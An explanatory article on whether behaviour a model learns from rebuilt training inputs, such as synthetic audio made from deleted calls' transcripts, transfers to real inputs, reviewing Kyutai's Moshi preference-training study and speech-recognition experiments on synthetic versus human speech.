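# Training on rebuilt contexts: does aligned behaviour transfer to the real inputs?

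## Why training contexts are rebuilt and what can be lost

Training on rebuilt contexts means training an AI model on reconstructed inputs because the originals no longer exist or the developer may not use them. For example, a company that runs a voice assistant may delete each caller's recording and keep only a transcript. If it later wants the assistant to learn from callers' complaints, it still has the complaints, the assistant's replies and the callers' words, but not the sound. It can have a synthetic voice read the transcript aloud and train the assistant on that audio. This practice is part of alignment, the work of making models behave as their users and developers intend. The central question about the practice is whether behaviour the assistant learns from the synthetic audio also appears when real people call.

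The *real context* is the input the deployed model received when it gave the response being judged. The *record* is whatever the developer kept of that input, such as a transcript, a log with names removed, or a summary. A *rebuilt context* is an input the developer makes from the record and uses in place of the real one. *Feedback data* consists of responses with ratings, corrections or preferences attached. Behaviour *transfers* when a model learns it on rebuilt contexts and also shows it on real ones.

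### How models learn from feedback

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y in a context x. Training on feedback adjusts the model to make good responses more probable, and developers do this in three main ways.

In imitation, someone approves a response or writes a better one, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain et al., 2020) also uses to define imitation. For a single example, the penalty is −log π(y|x), so it is large when the model gives the approved response y a low probability in context x. If 20% of the examples with one identical context have reply A and the rest have reply B, a model that gives A probability p and B probability 1 − p has an average penalty of −0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.2. The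 best-fitting model therefore reproduces the frequencies in its data, even when always giving the more common reply would be right more often.

A preference pair holds two responses to one context and a mark showing which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the second model. In the form that Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions*, give, training maximises the average of

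log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here y⁺ is the better response, y⁻ is the worse one, π₀ is a fixed reference model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The expression grows as the model raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the reference model. A small β lets the model move far from the reference.

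Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model itself produces during training. *COMEM* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant in which the model attempts the same problem several times, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

All of these calculations depend on the context x. A developer who replaces x with a rebuilt context trains the model to give the response there, and the model's behaviour in the real context then depends on how that training generalises.

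### Where the real context goes

Voice products show most clearly how part of the original input can be lost. According to *ChatGPT Voice*, OpenAI's help page for spoken conversations, the company keeps audio from the Live and Advanced modes alongside the transcript for 30 days. It may train on the transcripts if a general model-improvement setting is on, but on the audio only if the user has separately chosen to share it, so a user can share transcripts without audio. OpenAI also warns that the transcripts are not verbatim, especially when speakers overlap or there is background noise. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that the company trains on saved chats but does not by default use audio or recordings of live sessions to improve its services. Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that by default the company stores no Siri audio. For requests other than searches, it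 keeps data such as the category of the request and whether Siri completed it, which is too little to rebuild a conversation.

Deleting a recording destroys the real context only if the model received the audio. Anthropic's *What personal data is collected when using dictation* describes a feature that turns speech into text and passes the text to Claude as if the user had typed it, after which Anthropic deletes the recording. The transcript is therefore Claude's real context, and training on it requires no rebuilding. ChatGPT's Standard voice mode also transcribes speech before the model responds. Models such as Moshi, however, take in sound directly. For Moshi, Wu and colleagues discarded the users' recordings for privacy reasons and synthesised new audio for the users' turns.

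Text assistants have an equivalent gap in the documents they read. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a business user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Connectors let Claude read sources such as a customer's Google Drive, but the stored copy leaves out their raw content unless someone copied it into the chat. If a user rejects Claude's summary of a contract it read through a connector, Anthropic may therefore have the summary and the rejection but not the contract. By contrast, when a user who has turned off activity-saving sends feedback to Google, Google collects data from connected apps, along with uploads and the last 24 hours of chats.

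Privacy measures also alter the material that a developer keeps. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in shared clips before training on them. *Anonymization, Not Elimination* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough system that finds names in a transcript, edits substitutes into the recording and changes the speaker's voice. The result still sounds like a person talking, but the words and voice differ from the original.

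Some customers leave no record that a developer can train on. By default, OpenAI does not train on data sent through its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models, and it keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the company keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request. OpenAI says the organisations it works with hold health data, financial records and proprietary research. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from customers who had zero-retention agreements, with exceptions for some organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives safety monitoring as the purpose, and the company normally deletes the data afterwards. A developer who wants to improve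 a model for customers like these has to write or generate prompts that resemble theirs.

Routine logging can lose some of the context used by agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling software tools. A log may store text instead of tokens, the numbered pieces into which a model splits text. Converting that text back into tokens can give a different sequence from the one the model processed. The log may also store a summary instead of the full history the model had.

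### The problem in symbols

Let x be the real context and t the record it leaves. Many real contexts can leave the same t. For example, a caller can say a sentence in different tones of voice and produce the same transcript. Let y be a response that somebody approved after judging it against x. The developer draws a rebuilt context x′ from a distribution q(x′|t), for instance by giving the transcript to speech synthesis software, and trains the model on the pair (x′, y), but after release the model receives real contexts like x.

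Because the developer makes x′ from t alone, nothing connects x′ to y except t. Suppose also that t is legible in x′, as the words are in clear synthetic speech. Then the best-fitting imitator gives response y with probability

π*(y|x′) = p(y|t)

and p(y|t) is the average of p(y|x) over all the real contexts that leave the record t, weighted by how often each occurs.

Weihs and colleagues proved a result of this form, which they call policy averaging, for a student program that imitates a teacher with more information. The student learns the teacher's average action over all the situations that look the same to the student. Acting on this average can work poorly. In one of their examples, there are four doors. Opening the first earns 1 point and requires a code that the student could find by trial and error. Of the other three, one earns 2 points and two lose 2 points, and only the teacher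 knows which one is good. The teacher always opens the good door, so the student learns to open one of the three at random. It loses two-thirds of a point on average, although entering the code would have earned it 1 point.

Their student never receives the missing information. A voice model trained on rebuilt audio, by contrast, does receive the caller's tone after release. The formula determines how the best-fitting model behaves on rebuilt inputs, but not how it behaves on real ones.

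### Three conditions for transfer

A developer who counts on transfer assumes that the record is sufficient, the rebuilt inputs are realistic and the feedback still fits those inputs. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

A record is sufficient if it contains everything on which the right response depends, so that p(y|x) = p(y|t) for every real context. A transcript is sufficient for a question about opening hours, because the answer doesn't depend on the caller's mood. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state the matching condition for robots and simulated agents, where a teacher with a full map trains a student that has only a camera. The student can copy the teacher exactly if, given what the student sees, the teacher's action does not depend on the rest of what the teacher sees. Exact copying is impossible if the teacher acts differently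 in two situations that look identical to the student. To prevent this, they restrict the teacher during its own training to information that the student can also recover. This can't be done with stored feedback, because the users have already reacted to what they heard.

Zhang and colleagues made sufficiency measurable. They count a summary of an agent's history as sufficient if the agent, given the summary and its most recent steps, acts as it would have with the full history, and they reward a summarising model for producing such summaries. The test therefore depends on how the agent already behaves. If a voice assistant ignores distress in users' voices, a bare transcript will pass, even though users may be complaining about exactly that.

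Realism concerns only the inputs, which should look to the model like the ones it will meet. Checking this by ear or with an existing model can mislead. Xiao and colleagues trained speech recognisers from scratch on recordings anonymised by different systems, trained a matched recogniser on the originals, and tested them all on original speech. The recogniser trained on the originals is a *real-context control*, which shows how much performance is lost by training on rebuilt contexts. One anonymiser seemed tolerable when its output was checked with an off-the-shelf recogniser, which had a word error rate of 6.00%, against 2.06% on untouched speech. But a recogniser trained on that output had an error rate of 21.00% on original speech, compared with 2.22% for the control. The recogniser trained on the output of the team's own voice anonymiser did far better, at 2.46%.

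The same experiment bears on sufficiency. With that better anonymiser, word recognition hardly suffered, but the accuracy of a model trained to recognise emotions fell from 72.05% to 67.13%. The anonymiser preserves the words and the relative rise and fall of pitch. Some of what conveys emotion was evidently lost, or was kept in a form that did not carry over to natural voices, and the experiment cannot show which. The emotion corpus was also small, with seven hours of speech from ten speakers, and the experiment tested recognisers rather than an assistant's behaviour.

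Feedback fits a rebuilt context x′ if the person who approved the reply y for the original context x would also approve it for x′. The name-editing step that Xiao and colleagues describe turns a speaker called Jack from Washington into Rose from Amsterdam. A reply that greets Jack and gives him the time in Washington was right for the original recording but is wrong for the edited one. This makes a bad training pair, even though the developer's record may still contain everything needed to correct the reply. Transcription errors can cause a similar problem. If "don't cancel it" is transcribed as "cancel it", an approved reply that leaves the booking alone teaches the model to disregard an instruction.

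### The distressed caller

Suppose a support line receives 1,000 calls in which the callers say the same words, so the transcripts are identical. In 200 of them the caller sounds distressed, and the approved reply is to stop and check that the person is all right. In the other 800, the approved reply is to continue with the task. The company deletes the audio. To train its voice model, it recreates all 1,000 calls in a calm synthetic voice and pairs each with its stored reply.

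The model now has 1,000 near-identical inputs, 200 labelled "check in" and 800 labelled "continue". The best fit, by the cross-entropy calculation above, is to check in 20% of the time. Nothing in the data links checking in to the caller's voice. If the model behaves the same way on real calls, it checks in with 20% of the distressed callers and continues with 80% of the others, so it is right in 40 + 640 = 680 calls. Always continuing would be right in 800 calls, and a model trained on the real audio could be right in all 1,000.

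Using more realistic voices instead of the calm one would not change the best fit. Suppose the company buys a synthesiser that reproduces the real mixture of voices so well that no listener can tell its output from genuine calls. It still works from the transcript, which does not show which calls should sound distressed, so it produces 200 distressed voices and 800 calm ones and distributes them at random with respect to the replies. On average, 40 of the distressed-sounding calls carry "check in" and 160 carry "continue", while 160 of the calm-sounding calls carry "check in" and 640 carry "continue". The proportion of "check in" replies is 20% in both groups, so y still does not vary with the part of x that the record lost.

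The realistic version may even be the more harmful of the two. A model that already had some tendency to respond to distress might keep it after training on calm voices, because the data contains no distressed voices to train it away. When voices are assigned at random, the model is trained on 200 distressed-sounding examples in which checking in is no more likely than usual, which pushes directly against the tendency.

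Other training methods can change how often the model checks in, but they don't recover the lost information. Suppose each call yields a preference pair, with checking in marked as better in 200 pairs and continuing in 800, and the reference model finds the two replies equally likely. At the optimum of the DPO objective, the odds of checking in are 0.25 raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model again checks in on 20% of calls. With β = 0.1, it checks in on about one call in a million, so in effect it always continues. Reinforcement learning that gives one point for matching the stored reply also favours always continuing, because continuing scores 0.8 on average and checking in scores 0.2. A theorem in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) covers the general case for models that learn a score for each response from preferences. When the preferences depend on something absent from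 the data, the learned scores rank responses by Borda count, which in essence measures how often each response beats the alternatives, so if there are only two replies, the one preferred more often ranks first.

| How the model comes to act | Distressed callers answered rightly (of 200) | Other callers answered rightly (of 800) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on calm re-synthesised audio | 40 | 640 | 680 |
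| Imitation on realistic voices, distributed at random | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| Always continuing, as with reward for matching stored replies | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Training on real audio | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The figures for rebuilt audio are based on the assumption that behaviour on the synthetic calls carries over unchanged. If it does, the 800 is the more misleading score, because it looks respectable even though no distressed caller gets help.

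A company in this position has three ways to supply the information that the transcripts lack. Before deleting the audio, it could have labelled each call "distressed" or "not distressed"; for this task, that label and the transcript together are a sufficient record. It could also infer the voice from the replies, giving a distressed voice to every call whose approved reply was to check in. That restores the link between voice and reply only to the extent that the company guesses correctly what prompted the reply. If the agents had been reacting to long silences, the model would learn to respond to the wrong cue. Finally, the company could ask people to listen to the realistic synthetic calls and judge afresh which reply is right. Those judgements would vary with the voice, so a model could learn the correct rule from them, but they would be new feedback from people who already know to check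 in when a caller sounds distressed. Fresh judgements on the uniformly calm recordings would turn all 1,000 labels into "continue".

Only an experiment can show whether any of this happens in a trained model, because the arithmetic ignores the habits that large models bring from earlier training. The direct test is to train one model on real calls and a matched one on rebuilt calls, then compare them on real calls that neither has seen. The comparison needs a separate score for distressed callers, because the model trained on rebuilt calls could score 80% overall while failing every caller whose voice mattered.

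## Moshi: preference training on re-synthesised user speech

The published experiment closest to this test comes from Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris. Wu and colleagues collected conversations between the public and Moshi, Kyutai's voice model. They deleted the users' recordings, rebuilt the users' speech from transcripts, trained Moshi on the result and then had people talk to the trained model. They did not train a matched model on the original recordings, so the study provides only half of the comparison. It was an early attempt at preference training for this kind of model. Seven months earlier, *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, had described such research as "virtually absent".

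### How Moshi listens and speaks

Moshi is full-duplex, which means that it takes in sound all the time and can speak at any moment, even while the user is talking. Older voice assistants wait for the user to stop, transcribe the speech, write a reply and read it aloud. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes three parallel streams: the user's audio, Moshi's own audio, and the text of Moshi's words. A codec cuts sound into 80-millisecond frames and turns each frame into eight tokens. In every frame, Moshi receives eight tokens of user audio and produces eight of its own, plus one text token. It receives the user's words only as sound, without a transcript, along with tone of voice and background noise.

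Speech has fewer words than frames, so most text tokens are padding, a special token that fills frames in which Moshi has no new text to produce. Défossez and colleagues found that padding makes up about 65% of the text stream in English conversation. When Moshi is silent, the stream is all padding. Another special token marks the end of a run of padding, just before a word. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that inserting this token forces Moshi to respond. The text stream therefore determines both what Moshi says and when it says it.

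Before preference training began, Défossez and colleagues had already trained Moshi on more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation to turn it into an assistant. They gave the user a different random voice in each example, varied the volume, and sometimes added noise and echo. Most other full-duplex systems also depend mainly on synthetic dialogue at this stage because suitable recordings are scarce, according to *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). Moshi's earlier training makes it a favourable case for rebuilt contexts, because synthetic user speech might be a bigger change for a model that had learnt its role from real users.

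### From a live conversation to a preference pair

Wu and colleagues put Moshi online for many users, asked them not to share personal information, and let them talk about anything. They transcribed the users' speech with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and noted when each word began and ended. They then deleted the users' audio but kept Moshi's, and threw out examples with recurrent recognition errors, such as strings of meaningless letters.

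A language model, Mistral Large 2, used the transcripts to score Moshi's replies for helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, instruction-following and tone. It also looked for places where Moshi had talked over the user or failed to answer. Because language models do not judge timestamps reliably, the team also wrote a program to find interruptions and long silences.

Each bad reply became the rejected reply in a preference pair. If the content was the problem, Mistral Large 2 wrote a better reply, with instructions to keep it short, informal and cheerful and to change the original as little as possible. If the reply was acceptable but interrupted the user, the team kept the words and moved them to after the user's sentence. If Moshi had stayed silent, the silence was treated as the rejected reply and Mistral Large 2 wrote the preferred one.

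The team then needed audio for the users' turns. They followed a method from Défossez and colleagues, whose speech synthesiser works much like Moshi except that its audio runs two seconds behind its text. A word's position in the text stream determines when the voice speaks it, so the team could place every word at its original time. This preserved the pauses and rhythm of the conversation, but not the speaker's identity or the finer details of intonation. The team also synthesised the newly written replies in Moshi's voice.

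All the feedback came from a judge that read the transcript and did not hear the user. The team rebuilt the context from the same transcript, so the record contains everything the judge's verdict depended on. Unlike the approved replies in the example of the distressed caller, these labels cannot vary with a tone of voice that the record has lost. Transcription errors also do less damage here than they would with stored human feedback. If Whisper turned "don't cancel it" into "cancel it", the judge read "cancel it" and the synthetic user says it too, so the corrected reply fits the rebuilt context.

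However, such feedback cannot teach Moshi to respond to tone, and could even teach it not to. Suppose a user said "that's great" bitterly and Moshi apologised. In the transcript, the apology would look like a mistake, so the judge might reject it and write a cheerful reply instead. Training would then push Moshi away from a reply that was right for the original audio. Because the recordings are gone, nobody can count how often this happened.

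### The training loss

Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimisation with two changes to the standard formula: they counted only the text tokens, and they divided by the length of each reply. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log [πᵀ(y⁺|x) / π₀ᵀ(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|) log [πᵀ(y⁻|x) / π₀ᵀ(y⁻|x)] )

As in the standard formula, y⁺ is the better reply and y⁻ the worse one, but the context x is now the rebuilt one. |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the replies. πᵀ(y|x) is the probability the model gives to the text tokens of reply y, given the context and both speakers' audio during the reply, and π₀ᵀ is the same probability under the reference model. β ties the model to the reference, and the team set it to 0.3.

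Dividing by length stops long replies from dominating. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 200-token reply gains 2 in total and a 20-token reply gains 0.2, but both gain 0.01 per token. On the same data, ordinary DPO raised Moshi's accuracy on spoken questions only from 36.1% to 36.2%, while the length-normalised version raised it to 39.2%.

The team left audio tokens out of the preference loss because including them made training unstable. With them included, accuracy on questions fell to about 35% and the safety score to just under 70%, both slightly worse than before any preference training. The team suggests this happened because the synthesised replies had better content and timing but did not necessarily sound better. Another reason may be that the newly written replies came from a synthesiser and the rejected ones from Moshi itself, so a loss on audio tokens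 also rewards Moshi for sounding like the synthesiser. *WavAlign* (2026) describes the general form of the team's remedy, in which the developer chooses which token positions preference training may affect.

A loss on text alone can still teach timing, because the text includes padding in frames without words. When Moshi interrupts, the worse reply has words in frames where the better reply has padding, so training makes padding more likely while the user is speaking. When Moshi fails to answer, the better reply has words where the worse one has only padding, so training makes padding less likely there.

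The quality of the synthetic speech matters even though the loss is computed only on text. Moshi predicts each text token from the audio it has received so far, so anything it learns about when to speak and what to say comes from responding to a synthetic voice.

### Benchmark results

After retraining, Moshi improved on all five tests. Its average accuracy on three sets of spoken questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and its average score on two safety tests rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. The largest gain, from 61.8% to 70.4%, was on XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests and still answers safe ones. In one example conversation from Wu and colleagues, a user asks for the best way to break into someone's house. The original model offers tips, while the retrained model declines and asks whether the user has a different question.

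The team synthesised the spoken versions of XSTest and of two of the question sets, TriviaQA and Web Questions. Much of the benchmark evidence therefore comes from training and testing on synthetic speech, and a voice model can do worse with human recordings. The questions also suit a model that learnt from transcripts, because the right answer depends on the words and not on how somebody says them.

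### What each kind of pair taught

Before choosing a final training set, the team trained separate models on different kinds of pair. In the table, "replay length" is the number of words Moshi produces before reaching 20 padding tokens, so a higher number means a more talkative model.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Questions right (%) | Safety (%) | Replay length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Moshi) | – | 36.1 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
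| Content only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Moshi interrupted the user | 16,177 | 37.2 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All kinds | 154,301 | 39.8 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

The pairs that corrected silence account for nearly all of the improvement. They may have improved trivia performance because they teach content as well as when to speak. In each pair, the preferred response is an answer written by Mistral Large 2, a much stronger model, and the rejected response is silence. There were also more than twice as many of these pairs as content-only pairs. The experiment cannot separate the effect of learning to respond from the effect of the written answers or the larger quantity of data.

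Part of the gain on questions may come from longer replies, which have more chances to include the right answer. Across the team's runs, models with a replay length under 30 answered between 36% and 37% of questions correctly, and those above 50 answered about 39%. However, with β at 2.0, Moshi reached 38.2% with a replay length of only 34.5. Safety depended less on length, since ordinary DPO raised the safety score to 75.4% while keeping Moshi's replies nearly as short as before.

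Silence pairs make a model talkative because they all favour words over padding. In *Multi-Faceted Interactivity Alignment in Full-Duplex Speech Models*, Ohashi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2026) later showed how strong such one-sided pressure can be. They trained Moshi by reinforcement learning on several conversational skills at once, then repeated the training without the examples that reward staying quiet when a user pauses mid-sentence. The share of pauses in which Moshi started talking rose from 42% to 74%. When they instead removed the examples that reward prompt answers, the share fell to 29%, but Moshi took more than twice as long to reply after the user had finished.

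Wu and colleagues dealt with the problem by removing most of the silence pairs. By their percentages, the final mix has about 9,000 pairs whose only fault was silence, down from 72,000, and about 16,000 whose only fault was interruption. The safety score stayed at 77.8% and replay length fell from 81.2 to 51.4, still two and a half times its original value. *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such trade-offs largely to methods that jointly train what to say and when to speak. Its own method, DuplexPO, improved turn-taking without worsening the content of replies.

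The fall in safety after content-only training, from 70.9% to 67.7%, is harder to explain. All of it came from XSTest, where the score dropped from 61.8% to 55.4%, while the score on the other safety test, ALERT, barely changed. XSTest penalises both complying with unsafe requests and refusing safe ones, so the average does not show which became more common. The missing voices are an unlikely cause, because the words of each request were in the transcript, and the judge and the synthetic audio used the same words. The team also found that this model handled silence badly and sometimes produced noise when the user said nothing.

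The three kinds of pair depend on different information, and the rebuilt contexts preserve some of it better than the rest. Content corrections depend on the words, which the transcript keeps. Silence corrections depend on the words and their times, and the timestamps show any long gap after a question. Interruption corrections depend on more than this, because the timestamps show only afterwards that the user had more to say, while Moshi in a live conversation has to speak or wait before the next word arrives. A listener can often tell from a drawn-out sound or an unfinished fall in pitch that a speaker is only pausing. The synthesiser puts the pause in the right place, but it has no record of how the user's voice sounded just before it.

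Rebuilding should therefore harm the interruption pairs most, but the benchmarks cannot confirm this because none counts interruptions. The small gains in the table for those pairs are in trivia and safety, and they came from the smallest dataset.

The silence pairs may have a separate defect. Moshi's users had varied microphones and surroundings, and Moshi may sometimes have failed to answer because the speech was faint or noisy. If Whisper could still transcribe the words, the synthesiser would have turned them into a clear voice. Moshi would then learn to answer clear speech, which may not have been the problem, and would become more talkative without getting better at recognising speech in noisy rooms. Moshi's original training included noise and echo on the user's side, but Wu and colleagues do not describe doing this for the preference data.

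### A second voice

The team also used the preference data to train a second version of Moshi, which speaks in a slightly different female voice. The data had come from the first version, so Moshi's side of the conversation in the contexts was in the wrong voice, and the rejected replies came from another model.

Safety rose from 66.2% to 77.2%, a larger gain than for the original. Accuracy on questions rose only from 37.2% to 38.2%, and fell on one of the three question sets. Replay length rose from 19.3 to 91.3, compared with 51.4 for the first voice with the same data. Pronunciation may also have suffered. When Whisper transcribed the second model's speech, the share of words that differed from the model's own text rose from 3.78% to 5.88%, while for the first voice it fell from 5.70% to 4.89%.

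Wu and colleagues suggest a mismatch in the audio is responsible. The loss covers only text, but the model predicts that text in the context of audio, which here contained another model's voice. They found in early experiments that training could break down when the voices were very different, and they claim success only for similar voices.

The experiment is relevant to rebuilt contexts because it changed the sound of the conversation but kept its words and timing. Refusals carried over well, but control over how much to say did not. However, the altered voice was Moshi's, not the user's, and the two models already differed before the training. The second model was also trained on mistakes it had not made itself. A cleaner test would use one model and one set of replies, and change only the voice in the context.

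### The trial with human speakers

Benchmarks could not show whether the training worked in real conversation. Scores on the team's validation data sometimes did not reflect faults that were obvious to anyone talking to the model, such as noises during silences. The team therefore recruited fluent English speakers from the United States, Britain, the rest of Europe and Asia to talk to the original Moshi and the retrained one. The team gave them broad topics, some of them unsafe, and let them choose their own words. Conversations lasted from 30 seconds to more than two minutes, and the team collected four hours for each model.

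This is the study's best evidence of transfer, because the retrained Moshi had to respond to live human voices. A separate group read the transcripts and rated each conversation from 0 to 4 for coherence, engagement and helpfulness. After balancing the sample, Wu and colleagues compared 99 conversations per model.

In conversations of about 30 seconds, the retrained model scored higher on engagement, relevance and coherence. At about 90 and 120 seconds it was still more engaging, but the team reports trade-offs between the three measures. They point out that most of the training pairs correct the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had less training on later replies. Its talkativeness could also have contributed, since it may make the model seem lively at first but then lead it off the subject.

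Two details limit what the trial can show. First, the raters read the conversations instead of hearing them. They could see interruptions and delays in the timestamps, but a cheerful answer to an unhappy speaker would have looked fine if the speaker's words were neutral. The team acknowledges that the ratings may under-represent how the speech sounded. Second, the team adjusted the retrained model by hand before the trial, setting a "padding multiplier" to 2 after trying the model out. They chose 2.6 for the more talkative second voice, so the setting was presumably meant to make both models talk less. The good results at 30 seconds came from the training and this adjustment together.

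### What the missing control leaves open

The trial shows that Moshi was better with real speakers after training on synthetic users than before it, at least for short conversations. It doesn't show how much improvement was lost by rebuilding the users' speech, because nobody trained a version of Moshi in the same way on the real recordings. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and say that evaluations on real human audio could help to measure the trade-off. Until that is measured, the gain at 30 seconds could be nearly all the improvement possible from the feedback, or only a small part of it.

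Without the control, we also can't tell which of Moshi's faults come from the synthetic voices. If a model trained on real recordings also became two and a half times as talkative, the cause would be the preference pairs; otherwise it would be the rebuilt audio. The same comparison would show whether the difficulties in longer conversations come from correcting mostly the first bad reply, as the team believes.

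A developer could run this control with users who agree to let their recordings be kept for this purpose. Both models would train on the same pairs in the same order, and only the user's audio would differ. Kyutai's method would make the comparison unusually clean because its judge labels transcripts, so the labels would be identical in both versions.

However, the comparison would reveal only part of what rebuilding loses. It would show whether synthetic voices are realistic enough to teach lessons that depend on words and timing. It would reveal little about the loss of feedback on tone, because the labels would contain no such feedback, even for the model trained on real recordings. To measure that loss, the developer would need people to judge the replies after listening to the users, and a test in which the right reply changes with the speaker's voice.

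### Later training on real recordings

Kyutai has since trained Moshi on real human speech. Ohashi and colleagues took short passages from two collections of recorded conversations, Fisher (telephone calls between strangers) and Seamless Interaction (conversations by both improvising actors and ordinary people). They used one speaker's recording as the user's speech. Moshi produced several responses to each passage, and a scoring program rewarded it for staying quiet during pauses, answering promptly, giving brief signs of attention such as "uh-huh", and responding quickly after an interruption.

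With Fisher, the share of finished user turns that Moshi answered rose from 74% to 97%, and its delay after an interruption fell from 1.38 to 0.46 seconds. It also started talking during fewer of users' mid-sentence pauses, but the improvement was much larger on synthetic test speech (45% to 23%) than on human recordings (53% to 42%).

The loss of intonation should matter most for this kind of skill, but the study cannot serve as the missing control because Ohashi and colleagues did not train a matching model on re-synthesised versions of the same passages. They also used reinforcement learning, whereas the earlier team used preference pairs. The recordings are of people talking to each other, so they are real speech but not the real contexts in which Moshi made its mistakes. The researchers tested longer conversations with an OpenAI voice model in the user's place and have not yet run a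 trial with people.

Their results do show that real audio can bring its own problems. They applied the same training to PersonaPlex, a model that extends Moshi with control over its role and voice. Its score for handling unsafe requests fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher, but was 3.28 after training on Seamless. The team noticed that the Fisher version often answered harmful requests with "Yeah" and other short, agreeable remarks, much as people do in friendly phone calls. Kyutai released the Seamless versions and warns in its notes for *moshika-rl-seamless* that the conversational style of training data can affect safety. A developer who compares real and synthetic audio therefore has to use the same conversations for both, because otherwise an effect of conversational style could be mistaken for an effect of the audio.

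Other groups continue to work with artificial conversations. In *CharDuplex* (2026), a language model chooses where the user should pause to think and where a listener might say "uh-huh", whereas Wu and colleagues took their pauses from real users. *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* adds rewards for audio quality and for matching emotion to address a different weakness, the reliance on judgements of meaning alone. Ohashi and colleagues had the original audio but still transcribed both sides of the conversation before asking a language model to judge the content of Moshi's replies.

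## Speech recognisers trained on synthetic audio and tested on human recordings

Speech recognition studies often include the comparison missing from Kyutai's work on Moshi. Researchers train one recogniser on human recordings, as the real-context control, and another on synthetic readings of the same or similar text, then test both on human speech.

The usual score is word error rate, which is the number of words a recogniser gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the person said. If someone says "please cancel my booking" and the recogniser writes "please cancel my cooking now", it has made two errors in four words, a rate of 50%.

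### Children's speech

Recordings of children are scarce, partly for privacy reasons, and recognisers built for adults handle children's speech badly. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*, Goodarzi, Wabnik and colleagues (2026) tried to make up for the shortage with cloned voices. Their real training set had 9.5 hours of speech from 116 children, taken from ENNI, a collection in which children aged 7 to 12 tell stories about pictures. For the synthetic set, the team cloned the voices of 80 children from one clip each, about four seconds long. They removed "um", "uh" and "hmm" from transcripts in the same collection, then used the cloned voices to generate 16.6 hours of speech from them. The synthetic speech therefore contains none of these hesitations.

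They then trained copies of Whisper-small, a compact version of the recogniser that Kyutai used to transcribe Moshi's users. They tested each copy on recordings of 15 other children and on synthetic speech.

| Extra training | Word errors on real children (%) | Word errors on synthetic children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Real recordings | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| Synthetic speech | 16.4 | 2.1 |
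| Both | 9.2 | 1.9 |

Training on real recordings cut the error rate on real children's speech by 11 points, and training on synthetic speech cut it by 3.4 points, about 30% as much. The recogniser trained on synthetic speech made nearly twice as many errors on real children's speech as the one trained on recordings, but half as many on synthetic speech, so a developer who had only synthetic audio to test on would have released the worse recogniser.

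The team repeated the experiment with MyST, a collection of children's conversations with a science tutor. On other MyST recordings, training on real speech cut the error rate from 22.2% to 14.6% and training on synthetic speech cut it to 19.0%, though the real set was more than six times as long. The difference was larger when the MyST recognisers were tested on the ENNI stories, where real training cut the error rate from 19.8% to 17.7% but synthetic training raised it to 26.5%. Synthetic training can thus improve recognition on the subject it covers and worsen it on other material.

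*Evaluating Speech Synthesis by Training Recognizers on Synthetic Speech* (Alharthi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains why tests on synthetic audio hide its differences from human speech. A synthesiser tends to produce the most likely way of saying a sentence, so its output varies less than human speech. When examples of two words vary little, many different rules separate them perfectly, and the data don't favour the rules that also work on human speech. Human recordings vary more, so they eliminate most of the rules that don't work. A recogniser trained on them usually does well on synthetic speech, so its accuracy there is weak evidence that the synthetic speech closely resembles human speech.

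### How the size of the gap varies

In an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Effect of Purely Synthetic Training Data*, Hilmes, Rossenbach and Schlüter (2024) re-created a whole training set. They trained a synthesiser on 100 hours of audiobook recordings, used it to produce new audio for the same text, and trained three types of recogniser on that audio. An attention-based recogniser, the most modern of the three, had an error rate of 14.1% on clean human speech, compared with 7.5% for its control. The error rate of an older statistical design rose much less, from 8.1% to 10.0%.

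The team then gave the synthesiser the true duration of every speech sound. The attention-based recogniser's error rate fell to 10.9%, closing about half of the gap. True durations didn't help the third type of recogniser, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how one speech sound follows another. Kyutai's method kept the timing of each word, though not of the sounds within it, so it may have avoided some of the loss caused by inaccurate durations.

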